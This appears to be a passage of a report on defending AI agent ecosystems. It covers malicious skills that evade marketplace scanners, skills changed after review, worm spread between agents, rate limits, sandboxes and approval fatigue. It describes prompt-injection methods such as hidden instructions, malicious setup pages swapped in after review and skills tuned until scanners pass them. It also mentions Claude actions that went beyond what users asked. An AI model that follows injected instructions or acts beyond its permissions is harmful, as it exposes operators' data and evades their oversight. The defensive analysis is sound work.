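The same study found that the best scanner designed for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code but did much worse when the harm was in the written instructions. This weakness matters because, in Liu and colleagues' follow-up, 84% of the individual problems in malicious skills were in the main instruction file and only 8.5% were in program files. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found that 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story.

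### Skills that got through

No test shows how many malicious skills a marketplace's full vetting process stops, but several studies have found malicious skills that vetting missed. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already had security checks. The researchers had reported the skills to the registries, which had not yet confirmed the findings.

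Unit 42's five skills stayed available on ClawHub between February and May for different reasons. Two had nearly the same structure as more than 300 skills in ClawHavoc and delivered programs that steal data from Macs. By mid-May, ClawHub had passed one and had no verdict on the other. A third skill exploited scanners' file size limits. Another security company had disclosed it in March, but people could still download it two months later.

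The other two made money for their publishers without installing malware. One gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The second directed many agents to pool their operators' cryptocurrency so that the publisher could profit from the launch of a new coin. A scanner that looks for stolen passwords or infected files would be unlikely to flag either. Unit 42, a vendor, doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its five cases don't establish how often ClawHub's checks failed.

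Some attackers also hide instructions from reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) describes this practice, based on 35,878 submitted skills. This is again a vendor's finding, but in their follow-up, Liu and colleagues independently found instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. A person reading the displayed page can miss such text, but the agent still receives it.

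An attacker can also test a skill against a scanner before publishing it. In *AgentWorm*'s test on Hermes Agent, the install scanner blocked the worm's original payloads but let the adapted ones through. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits got skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and three scanners on skills.sh, and concluded that attackers can keep changing a skill until it passes.

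Vetting that catches 95% of malicious skills can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If an attacker submits twenty versions of a skill and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. An attacker who learns from each rejection would do better. For an agent worm, one success may be enough, because every infected agent can recommend the same skill. A marketplace can make repeated attempts harder by suspending publishers, but that doesn't help if the attacker tests the skill privately with the same scanner.

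### Skills that changed after review

A correct verdict can also become outdated if linked content changes after review. The security company AIR showed this in its June demonstration with a skill that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool and sent agents to an outside page for setup instructions. The page first led to the genuine documentation, but AIR then changed it so that agents would download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

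AIR also made the skill look trustworthy by getting it into a collection that already had about 36,000 stars on GitHub, then advertised it on Instagram. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this figure, but it comes only from AIR, which was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. Whatever the exact number, the skill passed the scanners because they checked only the package and not the page it linked to.

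A real attacker used a similar delay in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes copies of skills from Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies appeared on skills.sh on 5 July with harmless instructions and began to collect installs. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions, which led agents to run a program that steals passwords and keys. The attacker put these instructions in a secondary file that agents opened only when they needed to install Paperclip, so each skill's main page still looked normal.

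The skills stayed on the marketplace for about three weeks after the change. By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the group. Zenity Labs warns that installs aren't separate users, and some came before the skills were malicious. The hosting companies removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The same attacker had also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and researchers spotted each within two hours. Skills evidently didn't yet receive the same attention as ordinary packages. In August, Zenity (2026) announced that, by running skills in isolation, it had found dozens of malicious ones that evaded scanners, but this too is only a vendor's count.

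An attacker can sometimes take over a listed skill instead of publishing a new one. Skills.sh directs users to GitHub for the files instead of keeping its own copies. If a repository's owner changes their account name, someone else may be able to register the old name and put new files at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two marketplaces that depended on seven repositories exposed in this way. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the names to keep attackers from taking them.

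### Keeping a verdict up to date

Frequent checks would shorten the time an altered skill is available. A daily scan could have caught the Paperclip copies within a day of the change instead of three weeks, if the scanner had recognised the new instructions. To catch cases like AIR's, where the package never changed, the scanner would also have to follow links. But repeating a scan doesn't help if the scanner makes the same mistake each time. The oversized skill that Unit 42 found still had a clean result from VirusTotal two months after its disclosure.

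A marketplace can prevent unnoticed changes by distributing its own fixed copy of each skill. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend this, and ClawHub already hosts its skills itself. To change a skill, the publisher then has to submit a new version, which the marketplace can check. As with pinning, this works only if the copy includes any instructions the skill links to.

Some skills can't work with fixed content, however. A skill that compares prices needs current prices, and the financial adviser skill that Unit 42 found also downloaded its product list each time it was used. The marketplace could require such a skill to fetch only data in a fixed format, with no free text. This would keep out new instructions, but the publisher could still change which products the agent recommends.

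Limits at run time can stop some of the harm from skills that pass every check. The Paperclip copies had to send stolen passwords to the attacker's server, and AIR's skill had to fetch its script from an outside address. A sandbox that allowed connections only to a short list of addresses could have blocked both, even if nobody knew the skills were malicious. The skill that pooled cryptocurrency would have gained nothing from an agent without access to a wallet. These limits would do less against the financial adviser, because its harm came from its advice, which Marta would read and might follow.

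## How do rate limits slow an attack that spreads between agents?

A rate limit caps how many messages an agent can send in a given period, so it can slow an attack without recognising it. A scanner, by contrast, must tell a malicious skill from a harmless one, and a written warning works only if the model heeds it. The limit doesn't protect the first agent that reads a malicious post, but it gives other agents more time before the attack spreads to them.

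### Counting actions

A common way to set a limit is the token bucket. (These tokens are unrelated to the word fragments that a model processes.) The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the system refuses or delays the next action.

Suppose Marta's agent has a bucket for outgoing messages that holds five tokens and gains one every ten minutes. After a quiet hour the agent can send five messages at once, then one every ten minutes. In *t* hours it can send at most *b* + *rt* = 5 + 6*t* messages, which is 11 in the first hour and 149 in the first day.

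The size of a token bucket sets the largest burst of messages an agent can send, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. Both affect whether a worm can spread. By the 1/*p* rule, a worm that infects 63% of the agents it contacts can grow if each infected agent reaches more than 1.6 others on average. An infected agent with a full bucket of five messages could therefore start an outbreak before the refill rate had any effect.

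Simpler counters reset at fixed times, which allows bursts around each reset. If a site allows ten messages per clock hour, an agent can send ten at 1:59 and ten more at 2:00. A sliding window prevents this by counting the actions in the past sixty minutes.

### Where to put the limit

The same counter can sit in several places, and each leaves something uncovered.

| What the limit counts | What it slows | What it misses |
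|---|---|---|
| New accounts per owner | An attacker building up a stock of accounts | Agents that already have accounts when the attacker compromises them |
| Posts and comments | Flooding a forum | One post with many readers |
| Messages to new contacts | Spread by direct message | Spread among agents that already know each other |
| Tool calls | Deleting or copying in bulk | Damage from a single call |
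| Spending | Wasted model use, repeated purchases | Theft that costs the agent almost nothing |
| Visits to places where strangers write | How often the agent meets an injection | An injection in the first post it reads |

A forum can enforce limits on accounts and posts. The operator can enforce limits on tool calls, spending and visits, but only in the program around the model. Nothing enforces an instruction in AGENTS.md to send no more than five messages an hour, and a worm that edits the file can remove it.

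A limit on new contacts can also make each contact less likely to spread the attack. In *AgentWorm*, the worm's success rate was about 46% on the first attempt and 63% with retries. If a platform allowed only one attempt per stranger, the number of strangers each infected agent must contact, on average, to sustain an outbreak would rise from about 1.6 to 2.2.

### A model of an outbreak

*AgentWorm* estimates how its worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, using a model from epidemiology. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts *k* others and infects each with probability *p*. Operators clean a share *c* of the infected agents, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

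While few agents are infected, new infections multiply their number by 1 + *kp* in each cycle, and cleaning multiplies it by 1 − *c*. The model converts these factors into continuous rates by taking logarithms, which gives ln(1 + *kp*) for infection and −ln(1 − *c*) for cleaning. As the worm spreads, more of its contacts already have it, so new infections slow down until they only replace the agents that operators clean. The infected share then settles at

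*I* = 1 − [−ln(1 − *c*)] / ln(1 + *kp*).

The reproduction number *R* is the infection rate divided by the cleaning rate. The formula is therefore the same as *I* = 1 − 1/*R*, and the worm dies out if *R* is below 1. The table uses *p* = 0.63, the worm's average success rate in the laboratory.

| Contacts per cycle | *R* with 5% cleaned per cycle | Settled share | *R* with 50% cleaned per cycle | Settled share |
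|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.7 | 96% | 2.1 | 51% |
| 2 | 15.9 | 94% | 1.2 | 15% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 90% | 0.7 | The worm dies out |

If operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, cutting contacts from five to one per cycle hardly changes the outcome. An agent stays infected for about twenty cycles on average, which is long enough to infect others even at that rate. *AgentWorm* obscures this by labelling *kp* as *R*<sub>0</sub>, although *kp* counts new infections in a single cycle rather than over the whole time an agent stays infected. At one contact per cycle, *kp* is only 0.63, yet the worm still ends up in 90% of agents.

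A lower rate limit slows the spread. In the model, a worm that starts in one agent takes about 8 cycles to infect half of the 40,000 agents at five contacts per cycle, and about 25 cycles at one contact per cycle. The delay helps only if someone cleans agents in the meantime. Without any cleaning, the formula gives 100% as the share of agents eventually infected at any contact rate above zero.

Limits and cleaning therefore work best together. To make the worm die out, operators have to clean more than *kp*/(1 + *kp*) of the infected agents in each cycle, which is 76% at five contacts and 39% at one.

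*AgentWorm* doesn't say how many hours a cycle lasts, but the length matters because a longer cycle gives people more time to clean infected agents before the next one. Suppose operators clean half of all infected agents each day, and each infected agent makes one contact per forum visit. With six visits a day, operators clean only 11% of infected agents between visits, and the worm settles at 76% of agents infected. With one visit a day, the same daily rate means they clean 50% between visits, and the worm dies out.

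The researchers conclude, more pessimistically, that cleaning can't contain the worm and only controls such as a sandbox can. They varied the number of contacts as a property of the network but didn't consider that a platform could limit it. But their own curves show the worm dying out when half of the infected agents are cleaned in each cycle and each makes only one contact.

### One post, many readers

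The model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, drawn evenly from the whole population. In practice, many agents communicate in small groups, where a worm soon runs out of new victims. Network layout also affected spread in *Mind Viruses*, where an idea reached far fewer agents if the first agent could message only one other.

Some agents have far more contacts than average. In iTnews' *IM security*, the computer scientist Matthew Williamson explains that worms spread most easily on networks with a few highly connected members. Suppose 99 of 100 agents make one contact per cycle and the last makes 401. The average is five, as in the model, but the outbreak depends mostly on whether the worm reaches the last agent. A cap of five contacts per cycle would cut the average to about one without affecting the other 99. On such a network, a limit could do more good than the model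 predicts and inconvenience hardly anyone.

A rate limit slows the spread only if it counts contacts, which a cap on posts doesn't do. Suppose 1,000 agents read a malicious forum post, and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it. The post infects five of them on average. If each of those five posts once a day to another 1,000 readers, the number of new infections grows fivefold each day, while every infected agent stays far below any ordinary cap on posts.

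At that success rate, the outbreak shrinks only if an infected agent's posts reach fewer than 200 readers in total before someone cleans the agent or deletes the posts. A forum could get closer to this by limiting the audience instead of the number of posts. For example, it could show a new account's posts to only a few agents until a moderator or scanner has checked them. Deletion also works better on a forum than in private messages, because deleting one post keeps every later reader from seeing it.

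The model also gives all agents the same chance of infection, although the laboratory rates ranged from 40% to 84% depending on which AI model an agent ran on. It assumes that a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before and that operators never speed up their cleaning, even when most agents are infected. The 96% figure is therefore a poor forecast, but the interaction between rate limits and cleaning doesn't depend on its exact value.

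### Moltbook's caps

The skill file that agents use to join Moltbook gives different rate limits in two stored copies, one on Playbooks' *moltbook skill* page and the other on ClawHub's *moltbook* page.

| | Playbooks copy | ClawHub copy, first 24 hours | ClawHub copy, after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10 an hour | 1 every 2 hours | 1 every 30 minutes |
| Comments | 50 an hour | 1 a minute, at most 20 a day | 1 every 20 seconds, at most 50 a day |
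| Direct messages | Not mentioned | Blocked | Allowed |
| Requests to read | 100 a minute, including other requests | 60 a minute | 60 a minute |
| Suggested time between visits | At least 4 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Neither copy has a date, but the one on Playbooks is probably older. It gives the same instruction that Willison saw two days after the site launched, to visit every four hours or more, and it lacks several features that the other copy describes. If it is older, Moltbook cut the maximum number of posts from 240 a day to 48, and of comments from 1,200 to 50. An agent can still use up the day's 50 comments in less than 17 minutes.

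Over the same period, Moltbook started telling agents to visit eight times as often, which works against the tighter caps. An agent that reads 25 posts per visit would go from 150 posts a day to 1,200. At the highest published estimate, 2.6% of content contains injections, so the agent would read about 31 injections a day instead of 4. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the agent's daily risk rises from 2% to 14%. The site's cap on reading doesn't prevent this, since it allows 60 requests a minute, or 1,500 posts a minute at 25 posts per request. Operators can reduce the risk by ignoring the suggested interval and scheduling one visit a day.

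A site also has to enforce the limits it publishes. On 31 January, two accounts posted 4,999 times in one minute, which no version of these caps would have allowed. The caps may not have existed yet, the site may have failed to enforce them, or someone may have written the posts straight into the exposed database.

### How many accounts undo the cap?

According to ClawHub's copy, Moltbook counts requests separately for each API key, and so for each account. An attacker can multiply the allowance by registering more accounts. When Wiz examined the site at the end of January, it found no rate limit on registration, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple loop. Owners had an average of 88 agents each.

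With 88 established accounts, one owner could post 88 × 48 = 4,224 times a day, or about once every 20 seconds. Most purposes require far fewer accounts. Five can together post ten times an hour, which was the older limit, and thirty can together post once a minute. The two accounts that posted so quickly on 31 January produced 7,179 posts that day. Their operator would have needed 150 established accounts or 599 new ones to match this under the later caps. An attacker can avoid the tighter limit for the first 24 hours simply by creating the accounts a day in advance.

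The average of 88 may overstate how many accounts an owner can use. Both copies of the skill file require the owner to claim each agent with a public post on X, and allow only one agent per X account. Owners may never have claimed many of the 1.5 million registered agents. If Moltbook enforces the rule, 150 agents require 150 X accounts, and the strength of the cap depends on how hard the accounts are to get.

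Moltbook could also make all of an owner's agents share one allowance. This would stop one person from flooding the forum with many agents, but it would do little against a worm, because each agent the worm infects has its own owner and therefore its own allowance.

### The virus throttle

The best experimental evidence for rate limits comes from internet worms of the early 2000s. An infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and mostly returns to machines it has used recently. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) therefore proposed limiting only the connections to new machines.

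Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a limit into Linux. Their throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through at once. Any other connection waits in a queue, which releases one new address per second. A legitimate program that briefly exceeds the limit is delayed only a short time. A fast worm fills the queue, and when the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections.

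A worm that tries *s* new addresses a second adds about *s* − 1 to the queue each second, so it should fill the 100-address queue in roughly 100/(*s* − 1) seconds. For a test worm making 20 connections a second, that is 5.3 seconds, and the researchers measured 5.44. The throttle stopped the real worm Nimda in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through.

They then released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable computers, varying how many had throttles and running each setting ten times. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. When a quarter or half of the computers had throttles, it spread no more slowly. With throttles on three quarters, it infected only about half of the computers in the same time and hadn't reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every computer, it didn't spread at all.

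The throttle limits outgoing connections, so it protects other computers and not the one it runs on. This is why partial adoption did so little to reduce infection, although throttling a quarter of the machines cut the worm's traffic by about a quarter. In simulations of larger networks, limits on individual computers likewise slowed a worm only in proportion to how many computers had them, while limits on the internet's backbone routers worked about as well as limits on every computer. For agents, the equivalent of a backbone router is the forum or chat service, which can apply a limit to every member at once.

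However, an agent worm is harder to throttle than Nimda. Nimda had to try enormous numbers of addresses because most attempts failed, and this made it conspicuous. An agent worm that succeeds with more than half of its contacts can spread without making them so quickly. It may also contact only agents that the infected agent already deals with. The throttle allows unlimited connections to the five most recent addresses, and these may belong to the colleagues most likely to trust the infected agent. In *AgentWorm*, infected agents also passed on the worm in replies to ordinary messages, which a limit that counts only the conversations an agent starts would miss.

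### Attacks slow enough to pass

A worm that tried one new address a second would never have filled the throttle's queue, so it could have tried 86,400 addresses a day indefinitely. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) therefore proposes limiting the total number of new addresses a computer contacts over weeks or months, however fast it contacts them.

They treated an outbreak as a family tree, in which each infected computer tries *M* random addresses and each try has probability *p* of finding a victim. On average it infects *Mp* others. The family is certain to die out if and only if this average is no more than one, so the limit has to be

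*M* ≤ 1/*p*.

The worm Code Red could infect about 360,000 computers among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, so each try had about a 0.008% chance of success. By the 1/*p* rule, a limit of 11,930 addresses per computer would eventually have ended the outbreak. Sellke and colleagues calculated that a limit of 10,000 would have given a 99% chance of fewer than 360 computers ever being infected, compared with more than 359,000 in the real outbreak. Few people would notice such a limit, because ordinary computers rarely contact thousands of new addresses in a month.

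For agents, the same formula gives a much stricter limit. At a success rate of 63%, 1/*p* is 1.6, so each agent could contact only one new agent between cleanings. Under that limit, an outbreak starting with one agent would reach 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 agents on average before dying out. But no agent could do much on a public forum with one new contact a month. At a success rate of 0.5%, the limit would be 200, which would be enough for many agents to do their work. The better the model resists each message, the looser the limit can be.

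A worm can get past hourly and daily caps by spreading slowly, unless there is also a limit on the total. An infected agent that contacts one new agent a day would stay under those caps and, at the laboratory rate, infect about 19 in a month. Restarting the agent wouldn't help, because the worm's text stays in AGENTS.md. Rate limits also don't prevent attacks that need only one action, such as stealing a password with one message or deleting a folder with one command.

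### Limits in messaging apps

Agents that chat are more like people on messaging apps than like computers scanning for addresses. Williamson adapted his throttle to email and instant messaging. *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* relies on viruses sending mail much faster, and to more different addresses, than people do. For instant messaging, the iTnews article suggests letting users write freely to about five regular contacts and to two others per day. Few people would reach this limit, because they tend to chat with a small group that changes slowly, however long their contact list is. A worm would choose recipients without information about who is in that group, so it would soon message too many outsiders and exceed the limit.

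That last assumption is weaker for agents, because a worm that controls an agent may be able to read the agent's message history and find out whom the agent regularly talks to.

WhatsApp has limited forwarding among its users, though to slow rumours rather than attacks. In January 2019 it cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from twenty to five worldwide. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times, and later that month it reported that users were sending 70% fewer of these messages. The company's figure has no comparison group, but a large effect is plausible because the limit directly restricts copying.

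A similar limit could slow agents that pass on a link or skill name, which stays the same from one agent to the next. It would work less well against text that each agent rewrites, because the app would have to detect that the new wording is a copy. People can get around WhatsApp's limit in a similar way, by pasting the text into a new message.

### Has anyone tested this on agents?

None of the main experiments with agent worms tested a rate limit. Zha and Wang came closest when they stopped the spread by removing an agent's permission to send messages, which amounts to a limit of zero.

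The case for rate limits on agents therefore rests on a mathematical model and on worms that behaved differently. Researchers could test these limits with existing setups by capping new contacts at several levels and counting the infected agents after a fixed time. The tests would have to include cleaning infected agents, because without it they would show only that limits delay the spread.

### The cost to honest work

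Legitimate work also comes in bursts, so rate limits can delay it. Suppose Marta's flight is cancelled and her agent has to move forty appointments. If the agent can make five calendar changes at once and six more per hour, the job takes nearly six hours. Allowing forty changes at once would remove the delay, but would also let an attacker delete forty appointments at once. Marta could instead keep the limit at five by default and approve a higher one for this task.

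Refusing an agent's request in the middle of a task can be worse than delaying it. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes running eleven coding agents on a single API key in April 2026. Three crashed because of dropped connections and a server error, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The crashes weren't caused by rate limits, but they showed how badly agents can cope with interruptions. An agent that stops partway may leave half-changed files and lose track of what it was doing.

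The researchers then simulated agents sharing a server with a rate limit. With five agents, all finished. In the scenarios with ten or more agents, between 72% and 100% failed. A program that scheduled requests and retried failed ones reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 18%. In one scenario, limiting simultaneous requests without retrying still left 82% of agents failing, so most of the benefit depended on retries. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, and real agents that try again would probably do better.

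Designers can avoid much of this problem by delaying actions instead of refusing them, as the virus throttle does. If a service has to refuse, it can state how long to wait, as Moltbook does, according to ClawHub's copy. The program around the model can then wait and repeat the request without involving the model.

The scheduler in *HIVEMIND* also gives each agent a token budget. It warns the agent at 85% of the budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. That would limit the damage from a worm whose payload wastes processing power, one of the three payloads tested in *AgentWorm*, and the operator could resume a legitimate task where it stopped.

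### Charging agents in reasoning

A service can make each action take more computation instead of capping the number of actions. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents solve a word puzzle before they get access. The clues come from a mix of fields, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In an easy example, the answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which give "isles". Harder puzzles have more clues and more obscure answers.

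The word puzzles are meant to make the agent's model produce a lot of text, which takes up its user's time and money. Older tests no longer slow attackers reliably, because agents can solve the picture puzzles meant to keep out bots, and attackers with powerful hardware can easily do the calculations that other tests require. The service prepares the word puzzles in advance with a smaller model and checks an answer by comparing a single word. In the case with the largest difference, the service used about 4,900 tokens to generate the puzzles and the agent's model used 46,000 to solve them, a ratio that Kumar and colleagues give as 9.2. The average ratio for reasoning models was 6.4.

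The gate slowed agents, but all forty of their attempts succeeded. They took 17 to 30 seconds on average when the agent connected directly and about two and a half to five minutes through a web page. Only two of ten people solved enough puzzles without the internet, and six of ten did with it, after about eleven minutes. A site with human visitors would therefore need another way to let them in. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may need less effort.

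Kumar and colleagues designed the gate to stop attackers from overloading websites or copying them in bulk, which take huge numbers of requests. It would be a weak barrier to someone who wants only 150 forum accounts. At 46,000 tokens per account, they would need 6.9 million tokens, or $69 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The gate also uses extra energy, and the researchers acknowledge that small sites may not be able to afford it.

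Moltbook has something similar on a smaller scale. According to ClawHub's copy of the skill file, an agent has to solve a sum hidden in a garbled sentence before its post appears. Ten failures in a row lead to suspension. The puzzle is meant to show that the author is an AI, so it doesn't stop a malicious one. Agents that the site trusts can also skip it.

A fee makes most sense at registration, where an attacker has to pay for each new account. If a forum charged for every post instead, a worm's author would pay only for the first post, and the operators of the infected agents would pay for the ones that spread it further.

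## Why are these defences often switched off, and who can change that?

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm in every laboratory trial, but it protects only operators who turn it on, and the little evidence available suggests that few do.

### What public configurations contain

OpenClaw keeps its settings in a file called openclaw.json, and some operators publish theirs on GitHub. On 27 April 2026, *AgentWorm* collected every copy that GitHub had indexed, 104 files from 88 projects. Removing duplicates and unreadable files left 82. The study checked each one for a sandbox, limits on running commands, and gateway authentication, which makes anyone who connects to the agent prove who they are.

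| Type of file | Files | Limits on commands | Sandbox | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of settings that someone had used | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 (81%) |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 (14%) |
| Docker templates for others to copy | 7 | 1 (14%) | 0 | 6 (86%) |
| All readable files, including other templates | 82 | 3 (3.7%) | 0 | 51 (62%) |

Authentication was the only common control, and it does nothing against a worm. It keeps a stranger from opening a session with Marta's agent and giving it orders. But the prankster on Moltbook never opened a session. Marta's agent fetched his post during a session she had started, so authentication at the gateway didn't block it.

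Of the 36 backups, 29 came from people who had thought about security enough to set up authentication but had left the agent's own powers unrestricted. The researchers conclude that operators protect the wrong boundary. That is a little harsh, because authentication stops a different attack, and an agent that anyone can reach over the internet needs it.

The survey is weak evidence of how many operators use a sandbox. OpenClaw had about 40,000 active instances that month, and people who publish their settings are probably not typical. Companies, for example, have good reason to keep theirs private. Only 50 of the files came from actual use. Even if those were a random sample, finding no sandbox among them would be consistent with up to about 6% of operators using one.

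The files also contain only OpenClaw's own settings. An operator who runs the whole program in a virtual machine or on a spare computer has a boundary that the survey couldn't detect. The researchers may have missed some of OpenClaw's own sandboxes too, because they searched for the setting under a different name from the one in OpenClaw's current documentation. The true share is therefore probably above zero. Still, most operators probably leave the setting off, since that is the default.

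Templates can spread the same omissions to new operators. *AgentWorm* scanned 393 ready-made SOUL.md files from the two largest community collections and found no security instructions in 55% of them. Most of the others covered things like keeping API keys out of logs. Almost none told the agent to refuse other agents' requests to change its configuration. The paper puts the number that did at zero in one place and fewer than five in another.

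### What the controls cost an operator

A sandbox takes work to set up and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

A sandbox can also break ordinary tasks. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland describe building one for the code editor Cursor. Many routine commands for building or testing software need permissions that a simple sandbox would deny. When the sandbox blocked a command, Cursor's agent often kept rerunning it without asking for more permission. The agent recovered much better after the developers changed the error messages to state which restriction had blocked the command.

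Approval requests are the most visible drawback of these defences. *AgentWorm* cites fourteen GitHub issues from February to April 2026 reporting failures in OpenClaw's approval system. In one, permanently approving a harmless command also approved the shell that ran it, which defeated the purpose of asking. In another, an operator reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to approvals and then downgraded. At ten seconds per request, that would be 120 to 180 requests a day. The paper infers that such friction drives operators to give up on security. That is plausible, but one operator's complaint doesn't show how often it happens.

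### Do people read what they approve?

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code rather than OpenClaw. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier reports. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they look closely.

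Many users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests, a number that an operator with 120 requests a day would reach before midday.

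The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces human approval. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful on their own computers for approval to be a dependable defence.

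Sandboxed agents can ask for permission less often because they can't do as much damage. Anthropic measured its 84% reduction in internal use. At Cursor, Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others. The two companies measured different products, and perhaps different kinds of interruption. If the OpenClaw operator's daily 20 to 30 minutes fell by the same proportions, it would drop to 3 to 5 minutes at Anthropic's rate, or 12 to 18 at Cursor's. Over time, a sandbox might therefore save more effort than it takes to set up.

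### Letting a model approve

Having a second model answer permission requests also reduces how many reach the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. This keeps the agent's arguments and text on an attacker's web page from influencing the reviewer directly.

In the same study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had asked for, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it would interrupt honest work far less often than requiring a person to approve each step.

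Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise switch approvals off, but warns that it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Auto mode is particularly weak against worms. In the version Anthropic first described, edits to files inside the project folder skipped the reviewer, because the user can check and undo them later. An agent that keeps its persistent files in that folder could therefore change them without review, so the operator would still have to make those files read-only.

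### Who can change what?

Five parties can make these defences more common, and each controls a different part of the problem.

| Who | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's maintainers | The settings of a new installation | What operators switch off afterwards |
| ClawHub | Which skills it lists and what publishers must disclose | Attacks that arrive in messages |
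| Moltbook | Who may post, how often, and to how many readers | What an agent does on its operator's computer |
| The operator | The agent's permissions, sandbox and schedule | Other people's agents |
| The model provider | How well the model resists injection, and the defaults of the provider's own agents | OpenClaw's settings |

OpenClaw's maintainers have the most direct influence over the sandbox, and they have left it off by default. TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, kept this setting. The release improved security in other ways. It keeps passwords out of the chat history and the model's input, shows where a plugin comes from before installation, and can restrict the agent's file access to its workspace. An operator's approval of an automated task now expires if the task's behaviour changes, which makes a single careless approval less dangerous.

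The new version also makes the defaults matter more. Rudolph (2026) explains in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that the project removed or simplified many settings and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that new users could start their first conversation sooner. Users who never come across the sandbox setting will keep the maintainers' default.

The security company Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of them of high severity, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an automatically generated summary. Some let an agent keep permissions it should have lost partway through a task. The maintainers fixed every issue they could act on, but these fixes don't help operators who leave OpenClaw's controls off.

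In October, a user tested a later version on a Mac mini. His agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace, according to another automatic summary, ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026). OpenClaw's built-in security check rated the combination of web access and no sandbox as critical, though perhaps partly because the user's model was very small. Since the software can evidently detect the danger, it could offer to turn the sandbox on without the operator having to run a check first.

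Other agent products have gone further by turning on a sandbox by default. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in one with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the code editor Zed now does the same for its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026, though they aren't always used. In early 2026, only about a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran inside its sandbox.

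Model providers have also begun to replace human approval with automated review. OpenAI already enforced a sandbox in Codex, and in April 2026 it gave users the option of having a separate agent review any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In August, Anthropic made auto mode, which also uses an automated reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, but it left the sandbox optional.

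Providers can also train their models to resist injection, which protects OpenClaw operators who choose those models. In a test Anthropic paid for, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With no permission checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the newest Claude models and 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers reduced these rates to zero and 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the comparison between the companies may be out of date, but an operator's choice of model can make a large difference.

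OpenAI is also closely connected to OpenClaw, because Steinberger announced in February that he was joining the company and that a foundation would look after the project. OpenAI says it runs its own persistent agents with sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring. Home users of OpenClaw get few of these protections unless they set them up themselves.

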